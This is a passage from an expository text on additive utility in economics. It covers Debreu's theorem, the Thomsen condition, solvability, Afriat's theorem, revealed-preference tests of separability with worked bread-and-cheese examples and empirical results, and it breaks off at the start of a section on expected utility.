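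Many other curves pass through these four points, so the observer needs smaller steps. They can split the step from one loaf to two into two equal steps by finding an amount of bread b and an amount of cheese c such that (1, c) ~ (b, 1) and (b, c) ~ (2, 1). For this shopper b and c are both √2, or about 1.41, so u₁(1.41) = ½. Halving the step again gives u₁(1.19) = ¼. Because the utility is continuous, ever smaller steps determine it at every amount, giving u₁(x₁) = log₂ x₁.

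The procedure also shows why the utility is unique up to a common scale and separate constants. The observer chose freely where each term is zero and which change in bread counts as one unit. The ties determined everything else, including the unit for cheese.

Bouyssou and Pirlot apply the same idea to a consultant choosing an office. For the consultant, a rise from 70 to 78 per cent in the share of clients living nearby would just make up for five more minutes of commuting. If the share were already 78 per cent, it would have to rise to 88 to make up for the same five minutes. The two rises are therefore equal steps in utility. The consultant never has to say whether clients are "more important" than commuting, a question that Bouyssou and Pirlot think makes no sense in an additive model.

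They add that analysts seldom use standard sequences. People find it harder to say when two options tie than to say which they prefer, and many of the options are imaginary. Errors also carry over from one step to the next. If the bread-and-cheese shopper says 2.1 loaves instead of 2 in the first answer and makes no further mistakes, the sequence becomes 1, 2.1, 4.2, 8.4.

### Two goods and the Thomsen condition

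The calculation above assumed that an additive utility exists. With only two goods, independence does little to justify this, because any shopper who always wants more of both goods satisfies it. Debreu's theorem then needs another condition in its place, the Thomsen condition:

if (x₁, x₂) ~ (y₁, y₂) and (y₁, z₂) ~ (z₁, x₂), then (x₁, z₂) ~ (z₁, y₂).

Every additive utility satisfies it. If we write the first two ties as equations and add them, the terms for y₁ and x₂ cancel, leaving the third tie.

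Now take a shopper with the utility x₁ + x₂ + min(x₁, x₂), who gets a bonus for each loaf that has a piece of cheese to go with it. The following comparisons violate the condition:

| Comparison | Utilities |
|---|---|
| (0, 4) ~ (2, 1) | 4 and 4 |
| (2, 6) ~ (3, 4) | 10 and 10 |
| (0, 6) is better than (3, 1) | 6 and 5 |

The first tie means that going from no loaves to two is worth as much as going from one piece of cheese to four. The second means that going from two loaves to three is worth as much as going from four pieces to six. If utility were additive, going from no loaves to three would therefore be worth as much as going from one piece to six, and (0, 6) would tie with (3, 1). The shopper prefers (0, 6), so no additive utility fits.

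The condition comes from a geometric result about three families of curves in the plane, which Gerhard Thomsen proved for smooth curves and Wilhelm Blaschke proved in general. *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (Debreu 1983, a reprint of the 1960 paper) bases the theorem on this result, which concerns whether we can stretch the plane so that each family becomes a set of parallel straight lines. For a shopper, the families are the lines of constant bread, the lines of constant cheese and the indifference curves. Relabelling each axis with the utility of its good turns the curves u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) = constant into parallel lines. For the shopper who ranks by x₁x₂, plotting both goods on logarithmic scales does this.

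### What the third good adds

When three goods matter, independence implies the Thomsen condition. To see how, suppose that the shopper with the bonus also drinks wine, that wine doesn't affect how they rank bread and cheese, and that the whole ranking satisfies independence. Suppose too that a second glass of wine exactly makes up for having one piece of cheese instead of four.

Start with no loaves, four pieces of cheese and two glasses, (0, 4, 2). By the first tie in the table, this is as good as (2, 1, 2). Giving up a glass of wine for three pieces of cheese leads to (2, 4, 1), which is equally good, so

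(0, 4, 2) ~ (2, 4, 1).

Both bundles contain four pieces of cheese. By independence, they still tie if both contain six, so (0, 6, 2) ~ (2, 6, 1). By the second tie in the table, (2, 6, 1) is as good as (3, 4, 1), and swapping three pieces of cheese for a glass of wine leads to (3, 1, 2). This gives

(0, 6, 2) ~ (3, 1, 2).

Both bundles contain two glasses of wine, so independence requires (0, 6) and (3, 1) to tie. But the shopper prefers (0, 6), so the ranking violates independence. With wine, the observer could measure the change in cheese a second way, and the result differed from the first.

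The argument works only if some amount of wine exactly matches the change in cheese. Because of continuity, such an amount exists for small enough changes, but it may not exist for a large one. If wine came only in full bottles, there might be no match at all. Gonzales gives an example with three goods, only two of which can be adjusted to produce exact ties, where independence holds but doesn't imply the Thomsen condition.

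### Continuity or solvability

This suggests assuming the exact matches directly instead of continuity. Duncan Luce and John Tukey did so in 1964, and David Krantz, Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky developed the approach in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971). Their algebraic version of the theorem assumes restricted solvability, the condition that could replace continuity in Wakker's 1989 work. It holds if, whenever one amount of a good is too much to match a target and another is too little, some amount matches it exactly.

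This does not mean that enough of one good can make up for anything. Bouyssou and Pirlot imagine a firm that compares a software project with an investment in the cocaine market. Under restricted solvability, the firm can reject the cocaine investment however profitable it is. Unrestricted solvability is stronger and requires that the firm be indifferent between the two projects at some level of profit.

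The algebraic version also needs an Archimedean condition, which requires any standard sequence that stays between two amounts to be finite. If infinitely many equal steps fitted between one loaf and ten, each would add the same utility, so ten loaves would be infinitely better than one and no real number could represent the difference.

With these two conditions in place of continuity, independence is again enough when at least three goods matter, and the Thomsen condition is also needed when only two do. This algebraic version covers more cases. Krantz and colleagues showed that continuity over connected amounts implies both conditions, but the conditions can also hold without it. They do, for example, if each of three goods comes only in amounts of 1, 2 or 3 and the person ranks bundles by the total. The amounts have gaps, but there is an exact match wherever solvability requires one.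 Wakker proved that if the ranking is continuous over connected amounts and at least two goods matter, any additive utility for it is continuous too. With this result, Debreu's theorem follows from the algebraic one.

Solvability is also closer to what the observer does. In *Preference Foundations for Nonexpected Utility*, Köbberling and Wakker (2003) point out that it guarantees that the next amount in a standard sequence exists, as long as some available amount is large enough to overshoot it. In a passage quoted in *Continuity Postulates and Solvability Axioms in Economic Theory and in Mathematical Psychology*, they say that solvability is the main empirical meaning of continuity, and that stating it openly is better than assuming something stronger whose further implications for finite data are unclear.

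### What a finite list of answers can show

No finite list of answers can confirm continuity or solvability, since both concern infinitely many bundles. Nor can such a list refute either condition taken alone, because the amounts that would produce the missing ties may lie between those the observer asked about. Wakker shows that these conditions are nevertheless not harmless technicalities.

In Wakker's example, a person ranks the 27 bundles that contain one of three amounts of each of three goods. If we call the amounts 0, 1 and 2, the answers include

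(0, 1, 1) ~ (1, 0, 1), (2, 0, 1) ~ (0, 2, 1), and (2, 1, 1) is better than (1, 2, 1).

The full list of answers satisfies both transitivity and independence, but no additive utility fits it. Adding the equations for the two ties shows that (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 1) would have to tie in any additive utility, which they don't in the answers. The wine argument can't reveal this conflict, because one more unit of the third good outweighs any change in the other two.

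By Debreu's theorem, no ranking that is both continuous and independent could have produced these answers, but the answers don't show which condition fails. An observer who is sure of independence must give up continuity and solvability, while one who is sure of continuity must conclude that independence fails somewhere among the bundles they didn't ask about.

For a finite set of bundles, the observer can skip these conditions and check directly whether any additive utility fits. Bouyssou and Pirlot give a ranking of nine bundles that has no ties and satisfies independence. With one to three loaves and one to three pieces of cheese, it includes these preferences:

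| Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| (1, 2) | (2, 1) |
| (2, 3) | (3, 2) |

Each column contains one, two and three loaves, and one, two and three pieces of cheese. Any additive utility therefore gives the two columns the same total, but the preferred bundles would need a higher total. A complete ranking of a finite set has an additive utility exactly when no such conflict exists, for lists of any length and with ties allowed. No fixed maximum length is enough to check this for every finite set. For a given set, linear programming can determine whether an additive utility exists, because each answer is a linear inequality or equation in the unknown utilities.

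Even when an additive utility fits, a finite set may not determine its shape. In another example from Bouyssou and Pirlot, which has three levels of one good and two of another, the levels of the first good can have utilities of 0, 1 and 3 or of 0, 2 and 3. If the levels are one, two and three loaves, the observer can't tell whether the second or the third loaf adds more utility, because the ranking has too few ties to determine how much each one adds.

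The observer may not have a complete ranking either. *Revealed Invariant Preference* (Caradonna and Chambers, 2024) characterises when a set of answers fits some complete and transitive ranking that obeys chosen conditions, including separability. The paper illustrates the difficulty using a related condition on plans over time, but the example also works for independence. Suppose someone chooses a fruit for today and one of two plans, x or y, for the following days. They prefer an apple with x to a banana with y, and a banana with x to an apple with y.

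Suppose someone prefers an apple with x to a banana with y, and a banana with x to an apple with y. If they liked y at least as much as x, independence would require this with every fruit. A banana with y would then be at least as good as a banana with x, and an apple with y at least as good as an apple with x. Combined with their two answers, this would make an apple with x better than itself. So under independence they must prefer x to y, although the observer never asked them to compare x and y with the same fruit. If they also prefer cherries with y to dragonfruit with x, and dragonfruit with y to cherries with x, the same reasoning shows that they must prefer y to x. The four answers are therefore inconsistent with independence, even though they are transitive.

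### From local to global additivity

Even if every bundle has a neighbourhood in which the ranking is additive, joining these patches into one additive utility can fail when some combinations of goods are missing. To join them, one starts with a single patch, rescales the next to match it where they overlap, and continues until the patches cover everything. Wakker (1993), in *Additive representations on rank-ordered sets II. The topological approach*, lists several published proofs that rely on this argument.

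Here is one of Wakker's counterexamples, with the amounts shifted so that none is negative. The available bundles form a U made of three overlapping rectangles:

| Part of the U | Loaves | Pieces of cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Left arm | 0 to 3 | 2 to 5 |
| Base | 2 to 5 | 0 to 3 |
| Right arm | 4 to 7 | 2 to 5 |

The shopper's utility is x₁ + x₂, except that in the right arm each piece of cheese beyond the third counts double. This utility is additive in a neighbourhood of every bundle. In the left arm (0, 4) ~ (1, 3), so the fourth piece of cheese is worth one loaf. In the right arm (4, 4) ~ (6, 3), so it is worth two. The ties (0, 3) ~ (1, 2), (4, 3) ~ (5, 2) and (5, 3) ~ (6, 2) show that the first, fifth and sixth loaves are each worth as much as the third piece of cheese. An additive utility therefore cannot explain the difference by making later loaves worth less, and no single cheese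 term can fit both arms.

If all combinations were available, the observer could hold cheese at four pieces and move from the left arm to the right through overlapping patches. The value of the fourth piece relative to the third would have to change somewhere along the way, and the ranking would not be additive in a patch around that point. For example, the shopper with the utility x₁ + x₂ + min(x₁, x₂) has utility 2x₁ + x₂ when bread is scarcer and x₁ + 2x₂ when cheese is scarcer. This utility is additive on either side of the line x₁ = x₂, but it has no additive version in any neighbourhood of a bundle on that line, such as (3, 3).

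Chateauneuf and Wakker (1993) prove in *From local to global additive representation* that patching works on an open set of bundles if the whole set, every slice in which the amount of one good is fixed, and every indifference curve are each connected (in one piece). The proof adds one patch at a time, and the patches eventually cover the whole set because it is connected. The connected slices prevent contradictions like the one in the U, where the bundles with four pieces of cheese fall into two separate groups.

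The condition on indifference curves rules out a different failure, in which the patches fit together into one sum that misranks bundles that are far apart. In one of Chateauneuf and Wakker's examples, x₁ + x₂ represents the person's ranking around every bundle, yet the person strictly prefers (−1.4, 1.6) to (1.6, −1.4), although both add up to 0.2. Convexity alone is not enough, because a convex set of bundles can have indifference curves in several pieces.

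All three conditions hold when every amount of each good can be combined with every amount of the others, which is the case Debreu's theorem covers. His proof moved from local to global additivity at two points, and some readers criticised him for it. Wakker reports that Debreu later pointed to a 1938 book by Blaschke and Gerrit Bol, where the two-dimensional result appears in an exercise with little elaboration. Wakker concludes that both steps can be justified.

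## A finite list of purchases: testing additivity and bounding utility

Debreu's observer could ask about any two bundles, but an economist who studies real shoppers usually has only a finite list of purchases, perhaps a few dozen sets of prices and the bundle the shopper chose at each. From this list, the economist has to work out whether any additively separable utility fits the choices and, if so, what all the utilities that fit have in common.

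### Afriat's theorem

In week t the shopper faced prices pᵗ and bought the bundle xᵗ, so week s's bundle would have cost pᵗ·xˢ in week t. The bundle xᵗ is revealed preferred to xˢ if xˢ would have cost no more than xᵗ in week t, and strictly revealed preferred if xˢ would have cost less. GARP requires that if a chain of revealed preferences leads from xᵗ to xˢ, then xˢ is not strictly revealed preferred to xᵗ.

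Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that utility maximisation requires nothing more than this of a finite list of purchases. Dziewulski and colleagues state his theorem as the equivalence of four statements:

1. Some locally non-satiated preference fits the list. (Locally non-satiated means that every bundle has a better one arbitrarily close to it.)
2. The list satisfies GARP.
3. There are numbers uᵗ and positive numbers λᵗ, one of each per week, such that uˢ ≤ uᵗ + λᵗ(pᵗ·xˢ − pᵗ·xᵗ) for every pair of weeks s and t.
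4. Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility fits the list.

The inequalities in the third statement are Afriat's inequalities. We can read uᵗ as the utility of week t's bundle and λᵗ as the extra utility from one more euro that week. The inequalities then require that no observed bundle have more utility than linear extrapolation from any other week would give, which is true of any concave utility.

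Suppose a shopper makes these two purchases of bread and cheese:

| Week | Prices | Bundle bought | Amount spent | Cost of the other week's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (3, 1) | 5 | 5.3 |
| B | (2, 3) | (3.5, 0.9) | 9.7 | 9 |

In week B the shopper could have bought week A's bundle and had money left, but in week A they couldn't afford week B's. The purchases therefore satisfy GARP. Afriat's inequalities are

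uᴬ ≤ uᴮ − 0.7λᴮ and uᴮ ≤ uᴬ + 0.3λᴬ,

and one solution is uᴬ = 0, uᴮ = 1, λᴬ = 4 and λᴮ = 1. To turn these numbers into a utility, the observer writes down one linear forecast for each week and takes the smaller of the two:

U(x) = min{4(x₁ + 2x₂ − 5), 1 + (2x₁ + 3x₂ − 9.7)}.

At (3, 1) the two forecasts are 0 and 0.3, so the utility is 0. At (3.5, 0.9) they are 1.2 and 1, so the utility is 1. The first forecast is zero or less for any bundle that costs at most 5 euros in week A, so nothing the shopper could afford that week has a higher utility than (3, 1). Similarly, nothing affordable in week B has a utility above 1.

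The construction works for any number of weeks. Afriat's inequalities ensure that the smallest forecast at each purchased bundle is the one from the week it was bought. For any bundle within week t's budget, that week's forecast is at most uᵗ. The minimum of several increasing linear functions is increasing and concave, which gives the fourth statement.

GARP is also easy to check. Hal Varian's method is to record which bundles are directly revealed preferred to which, add all the indirect links with a standard algorithm, and look for a strict reversal. A computer can also solve Afriat's inequalities directly, because they are linear in the unknowns.

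The theorem assumes that shoppers can buy any fraction of a good. If goods come only in whole units, a shopper who passes over a cheaper bundle may like it just as much as the one they bought, since the money saved might not buy anything else. Dziewulski and colleagues report that a utility maximiser can then violate GARP, but not if they can spend the leftover money on a divisible good, even one that the observer never sees.

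### Why ordinary purchases cannot reject concavity

The first and fourth statements of the theorem hold for the same lists, although the fourth looks much stronger. If any locally non-satiated preference fits a list, a concave utility fits it too, so no finite list of purchases from ordinary budgets can show that a shopper's utility is not concave.

A shopper who maximises x₁² + x₂² prefers extremes to mixtures, so they spend all their money on whichever good is cheaper. When the prices are equal, they buy only bread or only cheese. The concave utility x₁ + x₂ also explains all of these purchases. At equal prices it makes every bundle on the budget line equally good, so buying only one good is among the best choices. The two utilities rank mixed bundles differently, but the shopper never buys a mixed bundle.

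*Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2021) traces this to what it calls partial observability. The observer sees one choice from each budget and can't tell whether the shopper would have been just as happy with another.

An observer who assumes there are no such ties needs the strong axiom instead of GARP. The strong axiom guarantees a utility with a single best bundle on every budget. If different price lists also lead to different bundles, the utility can be infinitely differentiable.

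Budgets of other shapes can make concavity testable. *Revealed Convex Preference* shows that GARP still guarantees an increasing, convex preference if the set of unaffordable bundles and the set of bundles that no affordable bundle dominates are both convex at every observation. This holds even for an infinite list. Quantity discounts can produce such budgets. Rationing usually doesn't, because it puts an outward kink in the frontier. GARP may then hold even though no convex preference fits the choices.

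### Testing for an additive utility

An additive utility with concave terms must meet a further condition. In week t, the last euro spent on each good adds λᵗ to utility, so the marginal utility of good i is λᵗpᵢᵗ. If a term is concave, its marginal utility can't be higher at a larger quantity. So whenever the shopper buys more of good i in week t than in week s,

λᵗpᵢᵗ ≤ λˢpᵢˢ.

In week B the shopper bought more bread and less cheese than in week A. The bread condition, 2λᴮ ≤ λᴬ, means that λᴮ is at most half of λᴬ. The cheese condition, 2λᴬ ≤ 3λᴮ, means that λᴮ is at least two-thirds of λᴬ. No positive λᴬ and λᴮ satisfy both, so no sum of increasing concave terms fits these purchases, although they satisfy GARP.

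The price ratios show the same conflict. In week A, the marginal utility of bread was half that of cheese. Having more bread and less cheese could only lower this ratio or leave it unchanged, so it should be at most ½ in week B, but that week's prices imply ⅔. Bread had become more expensive relative to cheese, yet the shopper bought more bread and less cheese. The larger budget can't explain this, because with concave terms the shopper would spread extra money over both goods.

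Varian (1983), in *Non-parametric Tests of Consumer Behaviour*, gave the general test, which lets every good have its own concave function. It applies Afriat's inequalities to each good separately but uses the same λᵗ for all the goods bought in a week:

uᵢˢ ≤ uᵢᵗ + λᵗpᵢᵗ(xᵢˢ − xᵢᵗ).

The unknowns are the λᵗ and the utility of each observed quantity of each good. All the inequalities are linear in them, so this test is about as easy to run as a test of GARP.

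Echenique (2019), in *New developments in revealed preference theory*, treats a narrower class, in which the same concave function applies to every good and utility is u(x₁) + u(x₂) + … . The observer can then compare purchases of bread with purchases of cheese, as well as purchases of bread in different weeks. If a shopper buys more bread than cheese in some week, the price of bread that week must have been no higher than the price of cheese.

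To combine such comparisons across weeks, Echenique forms a sequence of pairs of observed quantities. The sequence is balanced if each week appears as often on the left of a pair as on the right. His Strong Axiom of Revealed Additively Separable Utility applies to every balanced sequence in which each left-hand quantity is larger than its partner. Each pair has a price ratio, the price of the left-hand quantity divided by the price of its partner, and the axiom requires the product of these ratios to be at most one. A list of purchases fits a utility in this class exactly when it satisfies the axiom.

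The balance matters because the observer doesn't know the λᵗ. The ratio of two marginal utilities is a price ratio multiplied by a ratio of two λs. When each week appears equally often on both sides, the λs cancel from the product and leave only prices.

In the table, we can pair week B's 3.5 loaves with week A's 3, and week A's single piece of cheese with week B's 0.9. Each week appears once on each side, and the product of the price ratios is (2/1) × (2/3) = 4/3, which is more than one, so the purchases violate the axiom. Each pair compares quantities of the same good, so the violation also rules out utilities with a different concave function for each good.

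A single purchase can distinguish the two classes. If a shopper buys six loaves at 2 euros each and three pieces of cheese at 1 euro each, no common concave function fits, but separate concave functions do. A common function makes little sense for bread and cheese, because the comparison depends on what we count as one piece of cheese. A common function is more natural when the goods are amounts of money at different dates or in different outcomes of a gamble.

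Both tests assume that the terms are concave. With GARP alone, this assumption came free, but here it affects the answer. Suppose that each loaf is worth 1 up to 3.2 loaves and 2 after that, and that cheese is worth 5 a piece up to 0.9 of a piece, 2.5 a piece from there to one piece, and 1 a piece beyond. This utility is additive and increasing, and it explains both purchases:

| Bundle | Utility | Within budget in |
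|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 7.75 | both weeks |
| (3.2, 0.9) | 7.7 | both weeks |
| (5, 0) | 6.8 | week A |
| (3.5, 0.9) | 8.3 | week B |
| (3.35, 1) | 8.25 | week B |
| (3.2, 1.1) | 8.05 | week B |

The purchases in the table therefore rule out additivity and concavity together, but not additivity alone. *A lattice test for additive separability* (Polisson, 2018) derives an exact test that allows for errors and doesn't assume concave terms. When Polisson applied it to the food purchases of a panel of British households, additivity explained them with considerable success.

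### Groups of goods

Economists often want something weaker than full additivity, such as a utility in which food forms its own group. A group is weakly separable if the marginal rate of substitution between any two of its goods doesn't depend on the quantities of goods outside the group. This is Gorman's condition for budgeting the group separately. If food is weakly separable, utility has the form F(x, s(y)), where y is the food bundle, s(y) is its value as food, and x is the bundle of all other goods.

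Every list of purchases from a weakly separable utility satisfies GARP, both as a whole and for the food purchases alone, but so do some lists that no such utility could generate. In the following example, bread and cheese are the food group and wine is outside it. The cost of each chosen bundle is in bold.

| Bundle (bread, cheese, wine) | Week 1, prices (1, 4, 1) | Week 2, prices (2, 1, 1) | Week 3, prices (1, 1, 1) |
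|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 7, 3) | **32** | 12 | 11 |
| (2, 8, 1) | 35 | **13** | 11 |
| (6, 6, 3) | 33 | 21 | **15** |

The shopper prefers the third bundle to the other two and the second to the first, so there is no cycle. The food purchases alone give the same ranking. But in week 3 the shopper chose (6, 6) as food when (2, 8) was cheaper. If food is separable, the same preference holds with one glass of wine, so (6, 6, 1) is better than (2, 8, 1). In week 1, (6, 6, 1) would have cost 31 euros, and the shopper spent 32 on (1, 7, 3) instead. So (1, 7, 3) is better than (2, 8, 1), but in week 2 the shopper chose (2, 8, 1) when (1, 7, 3) was cheaper.

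*A test for weakly separable preferences* (Quah, 2014) turns this reasoning into an exact test. The observer looks for a ranking of the observed bundles within each group and an overall ranking of the full bundles. These rankings must agree with the direct comparisons and with the indirect ones involving bundles like (6, 6, 1), which the shopper could have put together but never bought. A weakly separable utility fits the list if and only if such rankings exist.

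In the example, the purchases determined how the shopper ranks the food bundles. Longer lists usually leave many pairs of food bundles unranked, and each way of ranking them has different consequences for the overall ranking. There are 40,320 ways to order eight food bundles without ties and more than two billion billion ways to order twenty. Varian's test for weak separability has the same difficulty in another form. Its inequalities are quadratic because it treats food as a single good whose price and quantity are both unknown, and multiplies the two.

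There is probably no fast way to solve this problem in every case. Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, in *Revealed Preference Tests for Weak Separability*, proved that Varian's version, in which F and s are concave, is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but a method that always finds one in polynomial time would also solve many other problems that researchers believe are intractable. Echenique (2014), in *Testing for separability is hard*, proved the same for separability without concavity, and thinks this helps to explain why economists nearly always assume separability without testing it. Additivity across individual goods is a stronger assumption, but with concave terms it is much easier to test because the observer doesn't have to guess the value of a group.

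Requiring concavity again reduces the lists of purchases that a separable utility can fit. Quah gives a list that fits a weakly separable utility, but no weakly separable utility that is also quasi-concave. If separability is not required, Afriat's theorem guarantees that a concave utility fits the same list.

### Two ways around the difficulty

Varian's conditions are hard to test in general, but the problem is manageable at the sizes that economists meet. Cherchye and colleagues turn the conditions into a mixed integer program. For each pair of weeks, a 0–1 variable records which week's bundle has at least as much utility as the other's. Once these variables are fixed, the remaining conditions are linear. Standard software searches through the combinations, discarding many at once. On a laptop, the test took 0.02 seconds for eight purchases, a quarter of a second for 24 and about 50 seconds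 for 120.

Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2024), in *Finite Tests from Functional Characterizations*, use an inexact test instead. Weak separability is easy to recognise in a complete demand function, so they estimate one from the purchases and measure its distance from weak separability. They also calculate how far the estimate could be from the shopper's true demand. They reject weak separability if the measured distance is too large for estimation error to explain.

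This test runs in polynomial time. With enough data, the analyst can make the risk of wrongly rejecting a shopper with separable utility as small as they like, and the chance of detecting one without it approaches 1. But the test never proves anything about a particular list, and it assumes that prices come from a fixed random distribution and that there is a known limit on how strongly purchases respond to income. The authors argue that the computational hardness comes from requiring an exact verdict for every list, including those that only just pass or fail.

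### What Spanish households' purchases showed

Cherchye and colleagues applied their program to a Spanish survey that ran from 1985 to 1997. They used 1,585 households, each with eight quarterly observations of 15 categories of non-durable goods, and asked whether everything except food, alcohol and restaurant meals formed a separable group. They also tested a stricter version, homothetic separability, under which a household with more to spend on the group increases its purchases of every good in it by the same proportion.

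| Condition | Households that pass | Random purchases that fail (average) |
|---|---|---|
| GARP | 91% | 11% |
| Weak separability | 54% | 48% |
| Homothetic separability | 0% | 99.99% |

Simply checking GARP twice would have been badly misleading. 83 per cent of households passed that check, including almost two-thirds of those that failed the exact test. Only 40 per cent passed an older shortcut by Varian, which guarantees separability for any list that passes.

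The last column of the table helps interpret the pass rates by comparing them with those of random purchases. For each household, the comparison uses 1,000 lists of random purchases that exhaust the same budgets. On average, 89 per cent of these lists satisfy GARP, so the households' 91 per cent is little evidence of careful optimisation. The difference between the two rates, called predictive success, averages 0.023 for GARP and 0.016 for weak separability, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average for separability combines many households that pass a test random purchases would usually fail with many others that fail a test random purchases would often pass.

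Small recording errors could also change many of the verdicts. Two tests that allow for random errors of about 0.3 per cent in the quantities can rule out separability for only 4 per cent of the households that failed the exact test, and non-separability for 63 per cent of those that passed. Both tests are deliberately cautious, but failing the exact test is still weak evidence against separability unless the data are extremely accurate.

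### Many goods make GARP almost empty

Spanish households faced 15 categories of goods, but modern shop records contain thousands of products. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, prove that GARP becomes easier to satisfy as the number of goods grows. They measure the share of all possible budget-exhausting purchases that satisfy GARP. In one example with two budgets, this share is 82 per cent with two goods and about 95 per cent with three. For a fixed number of observations, it approaches 100 per cent exponentially fast as the number of goods grows, provided relative prices stay within fixed bounds and continue to vary across goods.

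To see why, suppose that week 1's bundle is revealed preferred to week 2's and week 2's to week 1's. We can express each week's prices as fractions of that week's budget and divide week 1's price of each good by week 2's. Reversing the weeks turns each ratio into its reciprocal, so unless the ratios are all the same, their simple average must exceed one in at least one direction. Suppose it does when week 1's prices are divided by week 2's. Then week 2's bundle was affordable in week 1 only if the shopper had spent unusually much on goods that were relatively cheap in week 1. That is common with two goods. With 50 goods, most ways of dividing a budget spread it thinly, so the bundle's cost in week 1 stays close to the average ratio, and the two bundles are almost never revealed preferred to each other. Longer cycles must contain a step of the same kind.

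The effect is already large in data sets of realistic size. Crawford and Tian matched the price variation in their simulations to shopping records from 2,100 households in Denver. With ten observations, more than 90 per cent of possible purchases satisfy GARP once there are nine goods. With 50 observations, the share still reaches 95 per cent by the time there are 20 goods.

Separability makes the test informative again. With 24 goods and ten observations, these shares of possible purchases pass:

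| Assumption | Three groups of eight goods | Six groups of four goods |
|---|---|---|
| Utility maximisation only | 99.96% | 99.96% |
| Weak separability (at most) | 73% | 7% |
| Additivity across groups | 66% | 0.5% |

The figures for weak separability are upper limits because Crawford and Tian used only the two GARP checks.

Careful experimental design helps less reliably. Under one popular design with 25 budgets, 60 per cent of possible purchases pass the test when there are 20 goods. Another design adjusts each new budget so that the previous bundle is exactly affordable, which should make reversals easier to detect. But with ten goods, 97 per cent of possible purchases pass under this design, compared with 77 per cent under randomly drawn budgets.

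These shares count every division of the budget as equally likely. A real shopper who behaves inconsistently but spends most of their money on a handful of products would be easier to detect than the shares suggest. But satisfying GARP is little reason, by itself, to believe that a large set of shopping records came from someone maximizing a utility.

### Bounds on the utility

If a list does pass, many utilities usually fit it. Quah shows that for any complete ranking of the purchased bundles that agrees with the revealed comparisons, direct and indirect, some concave, increasing utility fits all the purchases and ranks the bundles in exactly that way. So if no chain of revealed preferences connects two purchased bundles, we can't infer which is better just by assuming that the shopper maximises a utility. An observer who knows the answer from another source, such as an interview, can always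 choose a utility that agrees with it.

Even an infinite list of purchases may not determine a unique utility. *The quasi-convex Rockafellar theorem* extends a version of Afriat's theorem to infinite lists, but its proof requires an arbitrary choice among the rankings that the data allow. The resulting utility is "neither unique nor canonically determined" by the list.

The purchases in weeks A and B do limit how much extra bread would exactly make up for reducing the cheese in (3, 1) to 0.9 of a piece. In week A, the bundle (3.2, 0.9) cost exactly 5 euros, so any bundle with 0.9 of a piece and fewer than 3.2 loaves is worse than (3, 1). In week B, the shopper revealed that (3.5, 0.9) is better than (3, 1). The extra bread needed is therefore at least 0.2 and less than 0.5 of a loaf, and for every amount in that range, some concave, increasing utility fits both purchases.

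If the observer also assumes additivity with concave terms, they can bound how quickly marginal utility falls. The consistent shopper from the first example bought (3, 6) at prices (2, 1) and (5, 5) at prices (1, 1). Let r be the marginal utility of a euro in week 2 divided by that in week 1. The shopper bought more bread in week 2, which requires r ≤ 2, and less cheese, which requires r ≥ 1. The ratio of the marginal utility of bread at five loaves to that at three is r/2, so it lies between ½ and 1.

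Under log x₁ + log x₂, the marginal utility of bread at five loaves is 0.6 times its value at three. Under the rival utility, 7x₁ − 225/x₁ + 16x₂, it is exactly half, the lowest ratio the purchases allow. The observer can conclude that the marginal utility of bread falls by at most half between three loaves and five, but cannot tell whether it falls at all.

### When more data lead to the truth

More data should narrow the set of candidate preferences, but not necessarily to a single one. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert study an observer who records a person's choices between pairs of options and, after each choice, picks a preference that fits all the choices so far. They ask when these estimates must approach the person's true preference, no matter which fitting preference the observer picks each time.

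The estimates converge to the true preference if the questions eventually cover the whole range of options, the preferences under consideration are continuous and locally strict, and some further technical conditions hold. A preference is locally strict if, whenever x is at least as good as y, there are options x′ and y′, as close to x and y as we like, with x′ strictly better than y′.

Continuity lets the observer extend an answer about one pair of bundles to nearby pairs. If the chooser strictly prefers (3, 6) to (10, 1), continuity guarantees that they also prefer any bundle close enough to (3, 6) over any bundle close enough to (10, 1). Without continuity, even millions of answers would tell the observer nothing about pairs they never asked about.

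Local strictness rules out indifference between all bundles, a preference that fits any answers and any purchases. An observer allowed to choose this preference could keep it whatever the answers were and never learn anything. If preferences are monotone, meaning that more of every good is better, local strictness holds automatically, because whenever x is at least as good as y, adding a small amount of every good to x makes it strictly better than y. Monotonicity therefore ensures that small changes break ties, so the answers carry information.

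The observer doesn't have to assume additivity for this to work. If the true preference is additive, the estimates approach an additive preference, so a limit that is not additive shows that the true preference isn't additive either. For purchases from budgets, Mas-Colell proved a similar result in 1978, using his Lipschitz condition on income and a boundary condition.

Learning the preference is still not the same as learning the utility, as Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) point out in *Recovering Utility*. Suppose the observer already knows the ranking of the bread-and-cheese shopper exactly, and after n answers represents it by

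(log x₁ + log x₂)/n.

Each of these utilities is additive and ranks the bundles correctly. But as n grows, the utility of every bundle approaches zero, and a utility that is zero everywhere describes someone who is indifferent between all bundles. The estimates therefore converge to a function that doesn't represent this shopper's preferences, even though the additive utility that does is unique up to rescaling and shifting.

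Fixing the utility of two bundles, say 0 for (1, 1) and 1 for (2, 1), prevents this particular failure. Chambers and colleagues give more general conditions for choices between payments that depend on uncertain events. In that setting, everyone prefers a payment that is larger whatever happens. For expected utility and several related theories, this agreement is enough to ensure that any data that recover the preference also recover its utility.

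## Bets and savings: separating utility from beliefs and impatience

We can also treat payments that depend on uncertain events as goods. Suppose a shop sells tickets on tomorrow's weather. A rain ticket pays one euro if it rains and a dry ticket pays one euro if it doesn't, so the bundle (3, 2) pays 3 euros in rain and 2 euros in dry weather. Economists call rain and dry weather "states".

The usual assumption is that people maximise expected utility,

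μ₁u(x₁) + μ₂u(x₂),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the probabilities of the two states and u is the utility of money. For payments today, next year and the year after, the corresponding assumption is discounted utility,

u(x₀) + δu(x₁) + δ²u(x₂),

where δ is at most 1 and is lower for more impatient people. Both are additive utilities, but with a restriction that Lensberg and Debreu did not impose. Every term is the same function u multiplied by a weight.

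### What a shared function adds

The restriction rules out some choices that other additive utilities allow. Suppose someone buys these tickets in two weeks, and thinks rain is as likely in one week as in the other:

| Week | Prices (rain, dry) | Bundle bought | Cost | Cost with the two amounts swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
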